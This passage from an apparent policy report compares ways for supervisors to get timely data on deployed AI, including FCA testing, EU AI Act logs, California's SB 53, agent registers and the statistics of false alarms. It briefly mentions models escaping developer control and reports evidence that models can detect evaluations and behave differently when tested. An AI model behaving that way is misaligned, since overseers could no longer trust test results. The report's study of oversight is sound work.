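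FCA staff can learn things from these tests that a questionnaire would miss, such as which measurements a firm relies on and what it does when they get worse. They also learn this while the firm can still change the system. But firms volunteer, each test ends, and the FCA has not announced any requirement for participants to keep sending data afterwards, so it might not learn of later updates to the system.

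Other firms had to wait longer for the lessons. In October 2026, about ten months after it named the first group, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice based partly on live testing.

In November 2026 the FCA addressed AI agents that can move money, arrange loans or invest for customers. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms must show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the agent.

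Existing rules require firms to monitor what happens to their customers and put problems right, as Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes. A product may also need a new assessment when it changes. For instance, an app that only displays financial information could need authorisation once it can arrange a loan.

The FCA has promised to assess agent services continually, including how they change over time, and to publish regular updates. It also plans a "policy sprint" with firms and technology providers. Neither Albu nor Business Quarter mentions a standard set of data that firms must send, or how often. As it stands, the FCA asks firms to watch their agents continuously, but it would still depend on asking them what they found.

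Better tools could help the FCA act faster on the information it receives. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the regulator wants to use AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner. But if its information about firms' AI still came from occasional surveys and voluntary tests, the software would only analyse old data more quickly.

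### What AI oversight still lacks

The systems that work best have an agreed data format, a legal basis for collecting the data, a defined event to count and staff who follow up. The table shows how these systems differ.

| System | What reaches the overseer | How often | Example of what it can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's data warehouse | Transactions and accounts | Daily to quarterly | Money transfers by country |
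| Austria's shared platform | Reports calculated from banks' records | Monthly and quarterly | Loans more than 90 days overdue |
| Resident examiners | Internal documents and conversations | Throughout the year | Breaches of a bank's risk limits |
| Sentinel | Summary results from medical records | When the FDA asks | Bleeding among users of a drug |
| Vaccine Safety Datalink | Updated medical records and counts | Weekly for new vaccines | Seizures after vaccination |
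| Flight-data sharing | Recordings without names | Routinely | Approaches outside set limits |
| The FCA's live testing | Test plans and results | During each test | Depends on the firm's system |

There are no common formats for AI mostly because authorities have not agreed on definitions, including whether a model that a firm buys and modifies counts as the firm's own. Austrian authorities had a similar disagreement over whether certain building loans counted as property finance. Under Austria's data model, banks therefore record the two kinds of building loan separately, and each authority groups them as it needs. Firms could likewise record "bought and modified" models as a separate category, so that supervisors could collect data before agreeing on a definition.

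Legal access is less of an obstacle in finance, because supervisors can already demand information from the firms they regulate. Getting information from the companies that supply the models is harder, because no financial supervisor directly oversees many of them. Rwanda obtained its data through a legal duty backed by fines, while the FAA promised not to use the data it received for punishment. A legal duty would suit basic facts, such as which model a bank uses. Near misses are easy for a company to keep to itself, so a promise like the FAA's would suit them better.

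Supervisors are short of staff almost everywhere. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) surveyed 42 financial authorities in early 2025 and found that 12 were already using generative AI in supervision, mostly to draft, summarise or translate documents. Only one had an application that its staff needed in order to complete a supervisory process. Outdated computer systems, worries about data security and a lack of technical skills held others back. Prenio also found that fewer than half of the authorities with working supervisory technology had tools for assessing financial risk.

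The biggest gap is probably that AI supervisors have no defined event to count. Doctors can usually recognise a seizure, and an aircraft's instruments record its speed, but a wrongful loan refusal looks like any other refusal until somebody examines it. Supervisors also need to know how often people use each system, as the FDA did with dabigatran.

Payments by AI agents may be the easiest place to start. Banks already record every payment and handle complaints from customers who say they did not authorise one. If banks marked the payments that agents made, a supervisor could calculate each week what share of them customers disputed and compare it with the share for ordinary payments. According to Albu, however, the FCA is still asking firms to work out how they would know they are dealing with an agent.

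## Which designs would keep watch on AI systems and their developers?

When supervisors began to use data on payments and flights, banks and airliners were already recording it. For AI, governments and companies still have to decide what to record, who keeps the records and when an overseer can see them. Some of the designs in the table are law, while others are only draft bills or proposals.

| Design | What it observes | Who holds the data | When the overseer sees it | Status |
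|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU logs and post-market monitoring | How high-risk systems behave in use | Suppliers and users of the systems | On request | Law, but the Commission proposed a delay |
| California's risk summaries | Risks from developers' internal use of their models | Developers, who send summaries to the state | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Law |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Models before use or release | Developers, with officials on site | During testing | Draft bill |
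| Usage statistics | What people do with a model | Developers | After about six weeks in Anthropic's reports | Voluntary |
| Agent registers and identifiers | Who runs an agent and what it does | The register's keeper, banks and websites | Possibly at once | Proposal |
| Cloud and chip reports | How much computing a customer uses | Cloud companies | Depends on the deadline | Proposal |
| Web observatories | Incidents in the news | The observatory | Soon after an article appears | Running |
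| Public testing | Behaviour in set scenarios | The tester | After each round of tests | Running |

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves most of the record-keeping to companies. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace dangerous situations and substantial changes. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 also requires *post-market monitoring*, in which the provider follows a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use.

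An authority can demand the logs, but companies do not send them routinely. The logs can make an investigation more accurate, but the authority still needs an incident report, a complaint or an inspection of its own to know when to start one.

Six months may also be too short. Press reports of the autonomous-vehicle incidents described earlier appeared after a mean of 170 days. An authority that learned of an incident that late would have less than two weeks to request the log before the company could delete it. If a supervisor asked for logs once a year, at the end of December, those from the first half of the year could already have been deleted.

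Keeping logs longer would increase the risk to privacy, because the logs of a hiring or credit system describe identifiable people. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a warning that companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without consent. Privacy promises to business customers can also limit sharing. A supervisor could avoid much of this problem by leaving the logs with the companies. It would send each company a calculation to run, as the FDA does with medical records, and receive only the totals. As soon as the supervisor suspected harm, it could also order a company to preserve particular logs.

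These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as those used in hiring and credit, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. Under the same proposal, the start date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would move from 2 August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest.

### California's rolling risk summaries

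AI companies often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, when outsiders can learn very little about them. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few ways of contributing, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

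The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. If each summary were up to date when it arrived, the state's information would be a month and a half old on average with quarterly summaries and six months old with yearly ones. The law sets no timetable for the assessments, so a summary could arrive on time but describe an old assessment.

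The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers can already file both these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents. Members of the public can report incidents there too.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill included assessments of internal use in its public disclosure requirements, but amendments replaced them with confidential summaries. Developers have a reasonable case for secrecy, since competitors could use an assessment of an unreleased model to learn what it can do, and attackers could use it to find weaknesses in its defences. The law limits access to state staff with a specific need to know. But independent researchers cannot check the summaries, so the state has to find any mistakes itself.

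The law handles trade secrets differently in documents that developers must publish, such as the report that accompanies a new model. A developer may remove sensitive passages, but it must describe and justify the removal as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. California could apply a milder version of this rule to the confidential summaries by publishing only the dates of each summary and the assessment behind it. Outsiders could then see how old the state's information was without learning anything about the model.

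The amendments also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped and staff stopped it before it hurt anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

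*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government the power to check their claims. The state still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Stronger duties may be hard to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

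### Government evaluators inside the companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives presented an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released draft text by 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, and that the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

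This design would give officials earlier direct evidence of what a model can do than any other design in the table. An evaluator could find a dangerous ability while the developer was still deciding whether its own staff should use the model. California might not learn about the same model until the next summary, up to three months later.

Tests at the developer reveal much less about what happens after release. A bank that installs the model adds its own data, instructions and tools, and any of these could cause errors that the evaluators never saw. A financial supervisor would therefore still have to watch the bank.

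Developers could object that evaluators would learn valuable secrets and might later work for a competitor. Confidentiality rules and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce this risk, although a long wait could make it harder to recruit skilled evaluators. Officials who work alongside a company for years may also become too deferential to it, as some resident bank examiners did.

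Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government staff. Hashim and colleagues also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so outside checks may begin well before Congress passes any of the bills.

What those auditors learn will depend on what they examine and when. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which mainly covers a system's results after release, from *assurance*, which also covers how people build and run the system and continues throughout its life. They tried their assurance method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts. The early results were positive, but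 neither tool resembled the most advanced general-purpose models. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a developer that chooses and pays them.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If training compute for the most advanced models kept doubling every six months, it would grow eightfold in that time. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately, but for the first 18 months the government would need to get the evidence for a halt from other sources.

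### Regular usage statistics from developers

Anthropic decides what to count in its usage reports and when to release them. A supervisor could instead require every large developer to send the same figures each month, such as how many conversations were about borrowing and how many answers users flagged as harmful. SB 53 does not require developers to send these monthly figures.

Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and relationships. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff can study the groups instead of reading the chats. Rao and colleagues, citing Clio's developers, write that broad groups protect individuals better but hide details that a supervisor might need.

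Publishing statistics more often makes the trade-off harder. Suppose a developer may report a category only if it contains at least 50 people. A new harm that affects 20 different people each week would never appear in a weekly report, but it would appear in a four-weekly report, which would count 80 people. To see the harm sooner, the supervisor would have to accept a lower minimum, receive small counts confidentially, or combine related categories. Combining categories might hide an unusual harm among ordinary problems.

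Business customers may object that the figures could reveal their plans. A bank that suddenly used a model for thousands of mortgage applications would not want its competitors to know. Industry-wide totals would usually hide this, but not if one bank accounted for most of the use.

Usage data also cannot reliably show what a user intended or what happened after the conversation. If a customer follows a chatbot's bad advice about a loan, the loss appears in the bank's records, so a supervisor would have to combine those records with the usage data.

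### Registers and identifiers for AI agents

When an AI agent moves money or orders goods, the bank or online seller may not know it is dealing with an agent. An *agent identifier* is a credential the agent presents with each action. A register links that credential to the organisation responsible, much as a vehicle register links a number plate to an owner. With both in place, a supervisor could trace a cluster of disputed payments to a single agent within days.

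Rao and colleagues mention a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, so that agents can carry their own credentials. But they found that identifiers were not yet standardised or mature. Watermarks, hidden marks in AI-generated text, are a weaker substitute because a hostile user can easily remove them.

Criminals would have little reason to register their agents. Banks could refuse or limit payments from agents without credentials, but a criminal's agent could log in as if it were the customer. The resulting statistics would cover only agents that identify themselves, so a supervisor should not treat them as a count of all agent activity.

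Identifiers create a privacy problem even if they contain no names. If the same agent bought a train ticket to Leeds at 8:05 and paid a clinic there at 11:30, someone who knew about the journey might work out whose agent it was. An agent could use a different identifier with each service, so that only the register's keeper could connect them. That would protect people's privacy from the services they use, but it would make the register an attractive target for hackers.

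### Reports from cloud companies and chips

An authority could check developers' compute notices against cloud companies' rental records sooner if those companies had to report large workloads. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report when foreign customers train certain large models.

Cloud reports could also cover inference, which the existing compute thresholds leave out. A steady rise in the number of chips serving a model would be an early sign that more people were using it or that it was doing longer tasks. Cloud companies may not always be able to tell training from inference, but the pattern of chip use gives some indication, because training tends to keep a large block of chips busy for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day.

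Customers might complain that such reports reveal trade secrets, especially because some large cloud companies develop AI themselves. But the cloud company already has the billing records, so a confidential report would give new information only to the authority. The authority could also ask for a range, such as 10,000 to 20,000 chips, instead of an exact number.

Reports from cloud providers would miss a developer with its own data centre, and Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that chips that log their own activity were not ready to fill this gap. Even complete reports would show only the amount of computing. A report that 20,000 chips were in use would not show whether they were running a harmless model or a dangerous one.

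### Public observatories and repeated tests

An observatory can start monitoring AI without a new law or companies' cooperation. The OECD's monitor is one example, but it covers only what journalists report, and people with a problem usually contact someone other than a journalist first.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A company that runs a chatbot will therefore probably hear about a fault long before a journalist does. Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. A supervisor could require the same and ask companies for regular counts of the complaints.

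US dam engineers have built an incident database that combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. The programme that runs it also runs a real-time notification database. AI incident databases involve much less cooperation, and most of the main contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

Public testing can reveal a problem before it harms anyone. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its AI safety tests in December 2026. A tester that runs the same scenarios on each new model could notice worse behaviour soon after release, if it runs them enough times. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of runs and an update raises this to 8%. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000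 runs of each, the standard error is about 1.1 points and the change is clear.

Good test results do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Rao and colleagues report evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in tests. Developers could also train their models on the published scenarios. Keeping some scenarios secret would help, but outsiders would then be less able to check the tester's work.

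### One model update under two designs

Suppose several banks use the same AI assistant to advise customers who have fallen behind on their loans. Each week it handles 5,000 conversations and prompts about ten complaints. On Monday 1 March 2027 the supplier updates the model, and the assistant starts wrongly telling 100 customers a week that they can skip a payment without a fee. The banks charge each of these customers the fee four weeks later, and 40 of every 100 then complain.

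Under a yearly review, the supervisor asks the banks to describe their AI systems as at 31 December. They answer by 31 January 2028, and the supervisor publishes its findings on 31 March. Under the other design, the supplier must tell the supervisor about an update within two days, and every Wednesday the banks report how many conversations and complaints they had the previous week. The supervisor investigates whenever a week has more than 20 complaints.

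| Date | Yearly review | Notice with weekly usage data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The update goes live | The update goes live |
| 3 March 2027 | – | The supervisor learns of the update |
| 7 April 2027 | – | The supervisor sees 50 complaints for the week to 4 April |
| 31 January 2028 | The banks' answers may mention the complaints | – |
| 31 March 2028 | The public may learn of the harm | – |

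The weekly data show the harm after 37 days, when the assistant has misled about 530 people. The yearly review reaches the supervisor's staff after 336 days, when the number of people misled is about 4,800. Even then, the staff will find the problem only if the questionnaire included a question about complaints.

The notice contains no sign of harm, but it becomes useful on 7 April, when the supervisor wants to know what changed before the complaints began. Without it, staff would still have noticed the problem from the weekly counts that day, but they would have had to search for the cause.

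A test could have found the fault even sooner. If the banks saved 500 past questions with correct answers and ran them on each new version, an update that got 2% of them wrong would produce about ten errors on the first day. The test would catch the fault only if the saved questions included some about skipped payments.

The banks may also notice the complaints and correct the assistant on their own in April. The yearly review would then describe a problem that had ended months before. Faster data help most when a bank does not look at its complaints or has a reason to ignore them.

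SB 53 has a requirement loosely similar to this notice. A developer must publish a report when it releases a substantially modified version of one of its most advanced models. But the developer decides which changes are substantial, by a method it describes in its own framework, and the report would not cover how a bank's assistant treats its customers.

### Compulsory or voluntary, confidential or public

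A supervisor that wants such reports has to decide whether to make them compulsory and who may read them. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. Some are meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes, and others to hold companies responsible for harm. Few achieve both, because companies are less willing to volunteer their mistakes if they expect a fine.

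A legal duty to report can change behaviour, but its wording matters. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI law with a short deadline but a vague definition of an incident could similarly let companies avoid reporting.

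Compulsory reporting systems usually cover only serious harm, although near misses are far more common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. In aviation, people report many near misses through a voluntary system that has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

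The US railway regulator copied this model, also with NASA's help, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. A voluntary programme for AI could easily have similarly low participation. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and they have almost no labour unions, which help to run one of aviation's other voluntary programmes. A promise not to punish companies is therefore probably not enough to get them to join. A government could require large developers to join a near-miss programme while protecting the contents of their reports.

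Confidentiality encourages people to report. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Full anonymity goes too far for most company reports, because investigators cannot ask a company questions if they do not know it sent the report. For AI, a sensible compromise would be to keep individual reports confidential and publish the totals.

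Collecting reports from several groups gives a more complete picture. Aviation authorities receive an estimated 91% of reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, mostly through one system. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7%. But too many separate reporting duties can be a burden. For cybersecurity incidents, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single entry point that forwards each report to the right authority would avoid much of this burden. The US Coast Guard already runs one for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies.

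### What practitioners say gets in the way

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in April and May 2025. They drew 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 from outside government, and 157 people at a larger event for NIST's AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers and published the results in March 2026. By then the comments were about ten months old, as old as ASIC's data when it published its review, so some of the technical obstacles may have eased.

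Participants repeatedly said that they lacked trusted standards for what to measure and what to do when a measurement looked wrong. They also often had no correct answers to compare an AI system's output with. When an agent uses one company's model, another's cloud service and a third's payment system, each company may hold only part of the log.

Commercial incentives make these problems worse. Participants said that companies have little reason to report incidents, that much of the information is proprietary, and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Some also worried about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if a supervisor judged banks by their complaint counts, a bank could improve its figures by making it harder to complain.

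Models with openly available weights are a particular problem because anyone can download and run them. One participant called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Their developers usually cannot see how people use them, so usage statistics would not cover them, and a recall would not work. Supervisors would have to rely on the firms that install these models, the cloud companies that run them and public reports of harm.

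## How often should a supervisor look, and what does looking more often cost?

Newer data help a supervisor only if what they measure has changed since the last reading, the new reading is reliable, and somebody can act on it. A weekly list of the companies that supply banks with AI would hardly change from week to week. A daily count of complaints about one small lender would vary mostly by chance. And if the committee that can order a bank to change its system meets every three months, a weekly warning will wait more than six weeks on average for the next meeting.

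Companies often lack a way to act on what they detect. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how companies monitor and control AI systems in use, and found that the methods rarely connected a warning to a responsible person and a response. Many of the studies described designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in real operation.

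### How false alarms add up

Suppose each check of a firm with no problems has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent. A supervisor that checks 100 such firms every working day will get one false alarm a day on average. If it checks a single firm 250 times a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 92%, because the chance of none is 0.99^250, or about 8%.

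The table compares this cost with the benefit of finding faults sooner. It assumes that a fault harms 100 customers a week, starts at a random time and is obvious at the next check.

| Frequency of checks | Chance of a false alarm at one firm in a year | False alarms a year across 100 firms | Customers harmed before the check finds a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1% | 1 | 2,600 |
| Quarterly | 4% | 4 | 650 |
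| Monthly | 11% | 12 | 217 |
| Weekly | 41% | 52 | 50 |
| Every working day | 92% | 250 | 10 |

Moving from yearly to monthly checks spares almost 2,400 customers per fault and adds 11 false alarms. Moving from weekly to daily checks spares only 40 more customers per fault and adds 198 false alarms. Daily checks could still be worthwhile if each customer stood to lose their savings, but probably not if they stood to lose only a small fee.

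Frequent checks also make it harder to spot real faults. If five real faults occur each year among the 100 firms, monthly checks produce 17 alarms, of which 29% are real. Daily checks produce 255, of which 2% are real. If each alarm takes two days of staff time, daily checks would occupy more than two full-time investigators, who might well stop taking alarms seriously.

A supervisor can reduce false alarms by raising the limit that triggers them. In the earlier example of an AI assistant for customers behind on their loans, about ten people complained in a normal week, and the supervisor investigated if more than 20 did. If customers complain independently of one another, complaints would exceed that limit by chance about once in 12 years. A supervisor watching 100 such assistants would get about eight false alarms a year. Lowering the limit to 15 would raise that number to about 250.

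The lower limit would catch small faults sooner. If a fault doubled the average to 20 complaints a week, a limit of 15 would catch it in 84% of weeks and a limit of 20 in 44%. The right limit depends on how small a fault the supervisor wants to catch and how many investigations it can carry out.

Real complaints are not fully independent. A news story about chatbots could prompt complaints at many banks in the same week, so false alarms would arrive in groups. Staff could investigate each group together, which would take less work than investigating every alarm separately.

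### Tests for repeated looking

Medical researchers have the same problem when they examine a trial's results before it ends. According to *Study design*, a single test may have a 5% chance of a false positive, but five tests during a trial have a 14.2% chance of producing at least one. Five independent tests would have a 23% chance. The chance is lower in a trial because each look includes the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

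Statisticians control the risk of false alarms from repeated looks by fixing the total chance of one in advance and dividing it among the looks, a method called *alpha spending*. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example from vaccine safety that compares the 28 days after vaccination with the following 56. If the vaccine is harmless, each medical event in those 84 days has a one in three chance of falling in the first 28.

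The researchers allow a total false-alarm rate of 5% and allot up to half of it to the first look, which comes after four events. They raise an alarm then only if all four fell in the first period, which would happen by chance 1.2% of the time. Otherwise they look again when there have been seven events in total, and raise an alarm if at least five fell in the first period. The chance of a false alarm over both looks is 4.9%. A supervisor could similarly compare complaints in the weeks after a model update with those from another period.

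This protection makes small problems slower to detect. Suppose a firm normally gets ten complaints a month. A supervisor that checks once and accepts about a 5% chance of a false alarm would set the alarm at 16 complaints. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 12 monthly checks, it would have to set the alarm at 20. If a fault raised the average to 16 complaints a month, an alarm set at 16 would go off in 53% of months, and one set at 20 would go off in 19%.

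The supervisor can recover some of the lost speed by adding up complaints across months. After three months of this fault, there would be about 48 complaints instead of the expected 30, a much clearer difference than 16 instead of 10 in one month. The weekly US vaccine checks accumulate evidence this way, as do the monthly checks in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

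In *Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post-market drug and vaccine safety surveillance*, Silva and Kulldorff recommend getting data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive. Frequent testing has a drawback. Silva and Maro note that, for a fixed error rate, testing after every event gives the lowest chance of detecting a real problem by the end of the study. But Silva and Kulldorff prove that for any plan with periodic tests, there is a continuous plan that performs better.

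These results are compatible because a continuous plan doesn't have to spread its allowed risk of error evenly across looks. In the vaccine example, if five of the first six events fall in the 28 days after vaccination, the seventh cannot change the result, so the researchers can raise the alarm at once without any extra risk of error. A supervisor should not wait to examine data it already has, but its test must account for every look.

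Waiting longer between analyses can make a trial much larger. *Bayesian adaptive trial designs for evaluating low-risk programmatic changes for quality improvement* simulated trials that analysed results after every 50 new participants per group and trials that waited for 250. When the two treatments were equally good, the trials that waited longer correctly concluded this more often (38.5% of the time, compared with 25.5%), but their median size was 25,000 participants, compared with 4,200.

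All these tests become less reliable if somebody later corrects the data. Suppose all four events at the first look seemed to fall in the 28 days after vaccination, but one turns out to have happened after that period. Three or more of the four would fall in that period by chance 11% of the time, more than twice the error rate for the whole study. Some researchers avoid the problem by freezing the data even when they know it is wrong, and others restart the test as if they had never looked.

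Silva and Maro propose setting the limits so that the error rate holds even if a certain number of events later change or disappear. This would suit AI incident databases, whose editors merge duplicates and correct dates. The supervisor would first have to find out how many events such corrections usually affect, because the error rate is no longer guaranteed if they affect more than the limits allow for.

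### When the outcome comes months after the decision

A bank can log an AI system's lending decision within a second, but nobody yet knows whether the borrower will repay. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for the outcome the *blind period*. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they did not make. Payment companies often wait 120 to 180 days for a full set of outcomes. The blind period lasts 12 to 36 months for loan defaults and can last years for some medical predictions.

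If a supplier updates a lending model every three months, it will have released four to 12 new versions by the time the defaults from one month's loans are known. With faster logs, the supervisor would learn sooner how many loans the model approved, but not whether it had approved the wrong ones. For people the model refused, there will never be a repayment record.

Solozobov proposes a score for judging whether a firm still has enough evidence about its model during the blind period. The version for fraud detection is

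*S* = *A* × (0.2*C* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*R* + 0.2*P*)

Every term runs from 0 to 1. *C* is the share of decisions with known outcomes, *F* is how fresh those outcomes are, *R* is how reliable the model's predictions are, and *P* is how closely current cases resemble the earlier ones. *A* lowers the whole score if *C* or *R* is below a minimum, so that high values of other terms cannot compensate for a serious gap. A score below 0.5 means the evidence is insufficient.

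Until outcomes arrive, a firm has to estimate *R* and *P* from indirect signs. Solozobov lists seven kinds: changes in the model's scores, changes in the input data, the model's confidence, disagreement between models, operational signs such as complaints, the first outcomes to arrive, and approximate outcomes from other sources.

Solozobov tested the first three indicators on 590,540 online transactions covering 182 days. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then tested it on five more 30-day periods. In one version he added increasing amounts of random noise to three inputs, and in another he combined noise with changed outcomes. The indicators reacted in all five periods in both versions. In a third version he relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate but left the inputs alone, and the indicators reacted in none of the five periods.

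The failure was inevitable because none of the three indicators uses outcomes. The same could happen in lending if a recession made people with the same incomes and credit histories as before twice as likely to default. Their applications and every chart of the input data would still look normal.

The five-out-of-five result is less impressive than it sounds. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the score differed enough from the score for the same period without the change. A real firm has no data for the same period without the change to compare with. The test also used only one dataset, and the changes to it were artificial.

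Solozobov suggests checking true outcomes at least every 30 days, because in a simulation the score fell below 0.5 after about 32 days even when nothing had changed. But this result depends on the assumed loss of freshness, about 2% a day, and on the weak fraud model's starting score, which was only just above 0.5. If evidence about a lending model lost freshness at a quarter of that rate, it would take 120 days to lose as much as the fraud model's evidence loses in 30. Solozobov presents the 30 days as a hypothesis to test in other fields.

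Firms can get some true outcomes early. A lender could track how many borrowers miss one of their first three payments, and a hospital could ask a second doctor to read a random sample of scans each month. These checks take skilled staff, so firms need to choose the cases carefully.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing this in stages. A hospital would first test whether its data had changed, then test whether the model's accuracy had fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, and finally identify which patients the change affected. The last stage matters because, as with the COVID-19 vaccines, a good average can hide harm to a small group. Few suppliers seem ready for this. A review cited in the paper found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered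 with the FDA.

### Whether the reports measure the right thing

Even prompt and complete reports may not answer the supervisor's question. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often use data collected to check compliance as if it had been designed to compare systems. Its main example is California's reports on *disengagements*, in which a self-driving test car stops driving itself or its human driver takes over.

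California's motor vehicle department collects these reports to describe each company's testing, not to rank companies by safety. A company with few disengagements may have a better system, or it may test on easier routes, such as quiet suburban roads rather than a crowded city centre. The older reports also left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

The federal crash reports don't include *exposure*, the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened. Suppose company A reports 20 crashes in a period when its cars drove ten million miles, and company B reports five when its cars drove one million. The counts make A look more dangerous, but A had two crashes per million miles and B had five. One mileage figure per company would correct that impression, which daily crash reports would not do.

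Often only the company has the exposure data, such as miles driven. Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers, which outsiders could not have done from the public crash reports. But Waymo chose the comparison and had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues think companies should take part in such studies if they disclose their methods and let others repeat the work where possible.

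One proposal is an *evaluation contract*, which starts from the claim somebody wants to make. Before collecting data, the evaluator would specify what counts as an outcome, the exposure, the conditions the claim covers, how events are recorded and who controls the data. For example, to find out whether AI refused more creditworthy people than human staff did, a supervisor would need a sample of similar applications handled by both, not just a monthly count of refusals.

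This is a position paper, and nobody has yet tested the contract on a real reporting system. The contract also sets a higher standard than supervisors sometimes need. A sudden jump in one firm's complaints is reason enough to call the firm, even if the figure is useless for ranking it against others.

### The burden on firms and supervisors

If a report takes a firm two days of staff time, reporting monthly instead of yearly would take 24 days a year instead of two. For 100 firms, monthly reports would take 2,400 days a year, the work of about 11 full-time employees. If a firm spent 60 days building software to produce the report automatically, it would save that much time in two and a half years with monthly reports, but only after 30 years with yearly ones. Frequent reporting therefore makes sense mainly for figures that firms can draw from existing systems and whose definitions will stay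 the same for several years.

False alarms also burden firms. Solozobov notes that harmless changes in data can lead firms to retrain a model unnecessarily and can make staff lose trust in the monitoring. If a supervisor demanded an explanation for every alarm, a firm might delay useful updates to avoid the questions.

Many supervisors would struggle to use more data. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 authorities and found that 40% were only exploring AI for their own work, 8% had little or no involvement with it, and 33% were running pilots. The share that had gone beyond pilots was 33% in advanced economies and 10% in emerging and developing economies.

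An authority can supervise AI without using it, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well it can supervise AI. A December 2025 study of 148 supervisors, which Fernández, Charnay and colleagues cite in a report for S&P Global, provides more direct evidence. In that study, 56% said they had limited capacity to supervise new technology, and 54% said they could not adequately assess AI tools and models. Only 2% had generative AI in sustained use.

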